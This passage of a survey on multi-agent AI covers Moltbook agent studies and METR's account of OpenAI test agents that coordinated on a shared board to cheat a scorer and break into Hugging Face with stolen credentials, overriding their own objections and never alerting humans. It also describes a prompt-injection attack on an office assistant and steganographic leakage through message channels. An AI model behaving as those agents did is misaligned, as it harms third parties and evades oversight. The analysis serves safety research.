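*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the agents are socialising or only producing posts that look social. It reports that they often write about their tasks, their owners ("my human") and the novelty of being observed. Agents that run on similar models might choose these subjects without ever reading each other's posts. In the laboratory experiments on naming conventions, researchers controlled what each agent saw, so they could separate the agents' influence on each other from tendencies they already shared. This is harder on Moltbook, where the agents' models, instructions and owners all vary at once.

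The studies also describe people's role differently. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions. *Let There Be Claws* says more cautiously that the platform limits direct human participation at the interface, and that the agents "may operate autonomously". An owner can still tell an agent what to write or give it a character to play. Agents connect with a digital key, so a person who has the key could presumably send their own text with it. Linking an account to a human operator is optional.

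Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of registered agents how many posts people wrote or steered. To estimate that, they would need the owners' instructions and a record of which posts agents made without being asked. Without this information, a striking post is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

### The shared message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main account of how they behaved as a group is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, whereas studies of Moltbook have mostly had to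 rely on public posts.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. A flaw in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually shared over 70,000 messages and files on one board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

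The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer and disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer. Sharing information didn't correct the mistake, because they had all taken it from the same source.

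#### Imitation

METR could sometimes distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a place on the board for messages addressed to it, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. The next day, an agent looked at a mailbox that was about seven minutes old and wrote that it would adopt the new convention. By 13 July, agents had used mailboxes for over 19,000 messages.

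It is harder to tell why so many agents joined the attack. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them reported an early success, so the odds of taking part rose about 36-fold, from 1:4 to 9:1. If every agent decided alone, the news must have caused the whole increase. But the agents may also have influenced each other. If each agent's odds were 55 times higher when everyone else had joined than when nobody had, news that raised the odds only 2.2-fold would have been enough, because each agent that joined would have drawn in others.

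The agents' stated reasons favour the explanation that they shared a motive. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the group. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent may not write down everything that influences it. One agent did mention the others when it overrode its own objection: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

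METR's records cover only the agents that used the board, so they can't show how often an agent with the same task would have attacked Hugging Face if it had never found the board. Also, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased model, so they would likely react to the same news in the same way.

#### Division of labour

One agent became the main coordinator of the early projects. It took over the notes of an agent that had the same task but less time left, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it. During the attack, other coordinators directed agents into separate "lanes".

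The agents also developed rules. A shared resource had an owner, and an agent could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the group information. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressured them. An agent can lose very little by volunteering. Suppose it has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chance of each of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points. The others gain 0.3 expected passes in total and the agent loses 0.05. It will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a sixth of its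 own.

METR didn't notice any free-riding. In a social dilemma, game theory predicts free-riding among agents that care only about their own result, so these agents must have had other goals or habits. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain the difference. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

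The group did several things that METR thinks a single agent could not have done, but it never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR found it hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

#### Dissent

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that recognised malicious activity and decided to stay out, and another that avoided disrupting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. The others numbered at most about 50, and some of them may simply have been busy with other projects.

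An objection could succeed when an agent raised it through the group's own rules. One agent asked for consent to email a researcher about access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. At the time, the group was preparing a much more serious intrusion.

No agent in METR's records alerted a human. A search of all the records found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some warned the board instead. The search may have missed cases, because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report discloses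 any important omissions.

### What the models predicted and what they left out

Game theory predicted the punishment of price cuts long before anyone simulated it. The softmax models of earlier sections would not have predicted it if applied to each day separately, because a seller in such a model has no reason to react to yesterday's prices. Predicting it requires a version of the game in which strategies can depend on the past. Models with several equilibria also allow for a sudden jump like the one in July, but they can't show whether influence or a shared motive caused it.

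Free-energy equilibria can represent the agents' false belief about the scorer. But the theorems that connect these equilibria to older concepts don't cover agents that misunderstand the game, or agents that change each other's beliefs during the game, as these agents did through the board.

All these models fix the players and their possible actions in advance, which is their biggest gap. In a correlated equilibrium, for example, a mediator exists from the start. OpenAI designed a test for isolated agents, which a modeller would have analysed as many separate one-player problems. The agents turned it into a different game when they found a way to communicate, and then added owners, vetoes and signatures. None of the models predicts which rules a group will invent.

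Kulveit's work on composite agents comes closest to describing what happened on the board. Agents wrote about "the collective", and one that hesitated to sacrifice its run reasoned that it should obey the collective. The group passes Dennett's test for the coordinator's projects, which continued when an agent ran out of time and passed on its notes. But nearly all the members were copies of one model with the same aim, so one could predict much the same behaviour from their individual goals as from the group's. A group of different models with different tasks would be a better test.

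## Proposals to build AI from many limited agents

Some researchers want to build groups of agents deliberately, deciding in advance what each agent can see and do and which messages can pass between them. The group of agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, was unplanned. In their position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) call a deliberately designed group a bounded multi-agent system. The paper's ten contributors include Gavenčiak and Ortega, who helped develop the models of a single limited agent. Those models describe limits that agents already have, whereas the position paper treats limits as something designers should choose.

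### Two ways to limit a chess program

Hyland and colleagues call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if limits on its information, architecture, resources or available actions keep it from achieving all those goals perfectly, or from doing so without cost. A calculator is practically unbounded for the sums it supports but bounded for mathematics as a whole, since it can't prove a theorem. So a bounded agent can still be excellent at a narrow task.

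They compare two chess programs. One stores positions it has met, with the move that worked best in each, and only looks up its move. The other stores no past games and chooses its move by playing through possible continuations. The first program improves with more memory but not with more thinking time, while the second improves with thinking time but not with more data. A designer therefore couldn't weaken the first program by halving its thinking time.

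Language models both remember and calculate, which makes them harder to limit. Hyland and colleagues raise the open question of whether designers can restrict one component, such as planning depth, without the agent compensating with other resources. For example, a model that can't plan ten steps ahead might recall a ten-step plan from its training text.

In the proposed system, one agent might plan, another retrieve documents, a third write code and a fourth check the results. Each agent has a contract specifying what it accepts, what it returns, which tools and data it may use, and what it must record. A coordinator, or "orchestrator", assigns the work. Voting rules, auctions or reputation scores can settle conflicts between agents that have different owners.

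### The arguments for dividing the work

One argument for these proposals concerns capability: organisations do things that none of their members could do alone. A general model could solve a new problem once, and developers could then turn the solution into a small specialised agent whose success rate and cost they can measure. They could also train that agent on new data without making a general model forget its other skills.

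Hyland and colleagues argue that using limited agents is efficient because simple tasks don't need an expensive general model, but they admit that communication and checking can cost more than this saves. They also argue that the approach is practical because each agent needs only the data for its own task, and an auditor can examine one component at a time. Different groups could also own agents that represent them, much as the car buyer benefited from advisers with different aims.

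They argue that many harms require several abilities or permissions at once. If no agent has them all, agents would have to exchange messages to cause such a harm, and a monitor can read or block those messages. They also expect narrow agents to be easier to understand and less likely to scheme. They cite the result that a softmax agent hedges against some errors in its reward.

The position paper reports no experiments. It relies on analogies and research about other systems to argue that a divided system is easier to interpret, that its agents scheme less and that they will correct each other. The hedging result is proved only for a single agent. The paper also notes that training a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on unfamiliar problems, which is evidence against its own case. An agent with little foresight may also choose a disastrous plan.

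### An office assistant in three parts

The most concrete design in the proposal concerns an office assistant that reads private files, browses the web and sends email. If a manager asks it to find a used van and write to the seller, the seller's web page might contain hidden instructions for AI assistants to attach the firm's latest bank statement to any enquiry. A language model receives both the request and the page as text, and it may follow instructions in either. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and they call the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta".

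Hyland and colleagues would divide the three permissions:

| Agent | Private files | Untrusted web pages | Outside messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Yes | No | No |
| Web agent | No | Yes | No |
| Mail agent | No | No | Yes, with approved content |

The web agent reads the page and fills in a form with the van's price, mileage and contact address. The hidden instruction may fool it, but it has no bank statement to send. If it writes the instruction in the mileage field, an ordinary program can reject the entry because it isn't a number. The statement would leave the firm only if the request got past the form, the records agent handed over the file, and the verifier that checks transfers let it through.

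Suppose each of these three safeguards fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If all three use the same model, and text that fools one also fools the others, the attack succeeds once in ten attempts. Independence is a strong assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Ordinary programs that check permissions are useful safeguards because persuasive text has no effect on them.

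The web agent's access also needs care, because a search query sends information outside the firm. If the records agent could write the queries, it could include the firm's bank balance in one. The design doesn't protect against a seller who lies about the mileage, since a false number also fits the form.

The division also makes the assistant less useful. If the page lists the van as available only on Thursday and the form has no field for availability, the mail agent may propose Friday. If the manager asks whether the van suits the firm's delivery routes, some agent has to combine web content with private files. The designers can allow this for a few checked numbers, but each exception takes work to specify and gives an attacker another path to try.

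### Measured gains and losses

Nobody involved in the proposal has measured how much this particular division reduces performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every design had the same tools and the same total limit on reasoning steps. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams. In one team, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the other, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them.

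| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an item, by contrast, usually takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. In a team, one agent handled the recipe and another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

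In a third kind of team, the agents debated each other and had no coordinator. This was the best design for office work, at 66.4%, and for web searches, at 34.7%. Across all tasks and team designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Teams with a coordinator also used 3.85 times as many tokens as a single agent on average, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion used 6.15 times as many. The paper calls this measure tokens in one place and turns in another. If the 3.85 average applies to office work, a team with a coordinator uses about 3.9 times as many tokens per completed task as a single agent. The divided office assistant could use more or fewer, because these teams had no separate permissions, forms or approvals. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the combined design on office work, about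 62% in the main results and 21% in a later passage.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it is a ratio of two fitted numbers, one of which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and because debate improved office work even though the single agent's success rate was already well above 45%. The strongest models in their main comparison were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since released better ones. If stronger single agents leave less room for improvement, designers will increasingly have to rely on safety to justify dividing the work among agents.

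Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent teams with single agents can't show whether a divided system is safer, because it had no attacker and did not measure scheming or leaks. One result seems to support the safety argument: errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. However, these figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

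*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) later measured the effect of team size on building apps. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the team's total kept rising as it grew. A team smaller than eight therefore costs less, even though each agent uses more tokens. For example, a single agent using 300,000 tokens would cost less than eight agents using 100,000 each, because the eight would use 800,000 in total.

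### From AI services to markets for agents

The proposal has a predecessor in K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that very advanced abilities were more likely to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from a single general agent. Hyland and colleagues also divide the system into parts, but their parts are agents that plan and respond to incentives. Designers can therefore steer them with contracts, reputation and voting. Using agents also brings back the strategic behaviour, such as collusion, that game theory studies.

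In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a coordinator writes the report. Such a network could emerge without anyone planning it, perhaps after someone introduces a better coordinator, and people might not notice at once. Hyland and colleagues want designers to build divided systems, whereas Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for those that form by themselves.

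Their main safeguard is a controlled market. Agents would trade services inside a sandbox, an environment with monitored connections to the outside world. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly. An agent that writes code could reach private data only through a monitored gateway. The other three layers of defence would be minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation.

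An agent that takes on a risky task would also deposit a bond and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Suppose cheating earns an agent 100 and the overseer catches cheating one time in five. A perfectly rational agent would cheat unless the bond were more than 500. An agent that follows the softmax rule with a β of 0.01 would still cheat 27% of the time with a bond of 1,000. A market designed for perfectly rational agents could therefore set its bonds too low.

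Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only if its agents can affect the real world, but that every connection to the real world is a possible escape route. People could approve important actions, but a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate them. The market is still an untested proposal, and the paper recommends building and testing prototypes, starting with narrow uses.

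### Advice for organisations

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian industry department in August 2026. The report's practical advice depends on who governs the agents. An organisation that runs all of them can set every rule itself. If several organisations share a platform, they need a common agreement. On the open internet, there may be no shared rules. The car buyer, for instance, could divide her own assistant into limited parts, but not the seller's.

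The report offers options without prescribing controls or committing the government to any policy. To keep errors from spreading, it first suggests considering whether the task needs an autonomous agent. If it does, the report suggests that agents exchange forms instead of free text. In one example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request on as free text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields for airport and class would have made the booking agent stop and ask. Forms that block an attacker's instructions can also expose missing information, provided the designers included the right fields.

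Reid and colleagues also suggest checking permission again at every sensitive action. Otherwise an agent without access to a file can request it from an agent with access, which may treat the request as already approved. They propose that shutting down a coordinator should also shut down the agents it started. They would cap the workload of people who review agents' actions, and have the organisation sometimes insert known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Their last suggestion is to test the whole system over many rounds, because agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together.

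Using models from different companies may make shared errors less likely, but it doesn't reliably prevent them. In the AI Village, a public experiment, a group of agents from more than one company was organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

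Industry has little experience with systems of many agents so far. In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents by design, except in coding tools that start several agents in parallel. Customer-service systems often passed a query from one agent to another, but usually only one agent was active at a time.

### Safe parts and a dangerous whole

A group of agents can do harm even if every agent keeps its contract. Suppose the records agent is allowed to give customers' balances to other agents, and the mail agent is allowed to send out anything another agent gives it. The balances can then leave the firm without either agent breaking its rules. Hyland and colleagues accept this objection and say that the field needs theorems about when safe parts make a safe whole. Until such theorems exist, they write, modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than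 a safety guarantee".

The problem gets harder as systems grow, because three agents have six possible one-way channels between them and twenty have 380. Closing most of the channels helps, but the open ones can still carry hidden information. If an agent can choose any of 16 harmless words in a message, each choice carries four bits, so 14 messages are enough to leak a 16-digit card number. Reid and colleagues suggest having another program paraphrase messages, which blocks many such codes but not all. Limiting the number of messages would also slow the leak.

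The arguments for capability and safety are also in tension. Hyland and colleagues illustrate the safety argument with a diagram in which a group is never better at any one ability than its best member, though they admit that abilities may combine in other ways. But the capability argument relies on groups doing things that no member can do, and nothing ensures that only the useful abilities will grow. Limiting each agent therefore doesn't remove the need to test what the whole group can do.

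A coordinator that sees everything and commands every agent would bring back the single powerful system that the design is meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues reply that the coordinator should be limited too. It could be allowed only to assign tasks, several coordinators could check each other, and people could make the most important decisions. Limiting the coordinator is reasonable for the office assistant, whose coordinator doesn't need to read the bank statement to know which agent holds it. It is harder for financial analysis, where the coordinator has to combine the findings. More coordinators would also add communication overhead, and a coordinator that sees only summaries may miss an error in the details.

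### General tasks and dual-use abilities

Scientific research and complex planning may not divide neatly into parts. Hyland and colleagues would send such tasks to general agents, which they don't want to ban, or to people. This requires a way to recognise in advance which tasks need generality, and they list estimating a task's requirements before solving it as an open problem. The system would also still contain a general agent. Using it less often reduces the opportunities for harm, but doesn't make each use less dangerous.

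The same ability can also be both useful and harmful. An agent that can plan a good sales campaign could plan a fraud. Proponents reply that designers can separate the steps that lead to harm even if they can't separate the abilities. For example, one agent could propose an action and another approve it, or one could know a secret and another communicate with the outside world.

That reply works better for permissions than for abilities. The three office agents could be copies of one general model, because their safety comes from what the software lets each one access. Removing a model's ability to manipulate people is much harder if the model needs to understand people to be helpful. A planner with no power to act can still cause harm if it is good at persuading whoever approves its plans. The evidence for separating permissions therefore shouldn't count as evidence that developers can build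 models without dangerous abilities.

### Who would accept the limits

Developers have reasons to remove limits. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that companies compete to build one product for many uses, and that larger general models have improved predictably. They hope more research will make systems of many limited agents competitive. They point out that the European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models, which gives companies some reason to prefer specialised ones.

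Tomašev and colleagues describe how competition could undermine safety even when the limits are worth their cost. Suppose a check costs $1 per job and prevents a $50,000 leak once in 10,000 jobs, or an average loss of $5 per job. If the firm's customers bear that loss, the firm does better without the check. The proposed remedies include legal liability, insurance, and safety certificates that let careful sellers charge more. Tomašev and colleagues concede that certificates will be hard to price, because the risks of a complex task are sometimes impossible to estimate beforehand.

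Reid and colleagues found that companies already often place tight restrictions on agents that deal with customers, to protect their reputation or satisfy regulators. Many broader agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't predict. By contrast, a consumer who installs a general agent such as OpenClaw at home can give it private files, web access and an email account without anyone's approval.
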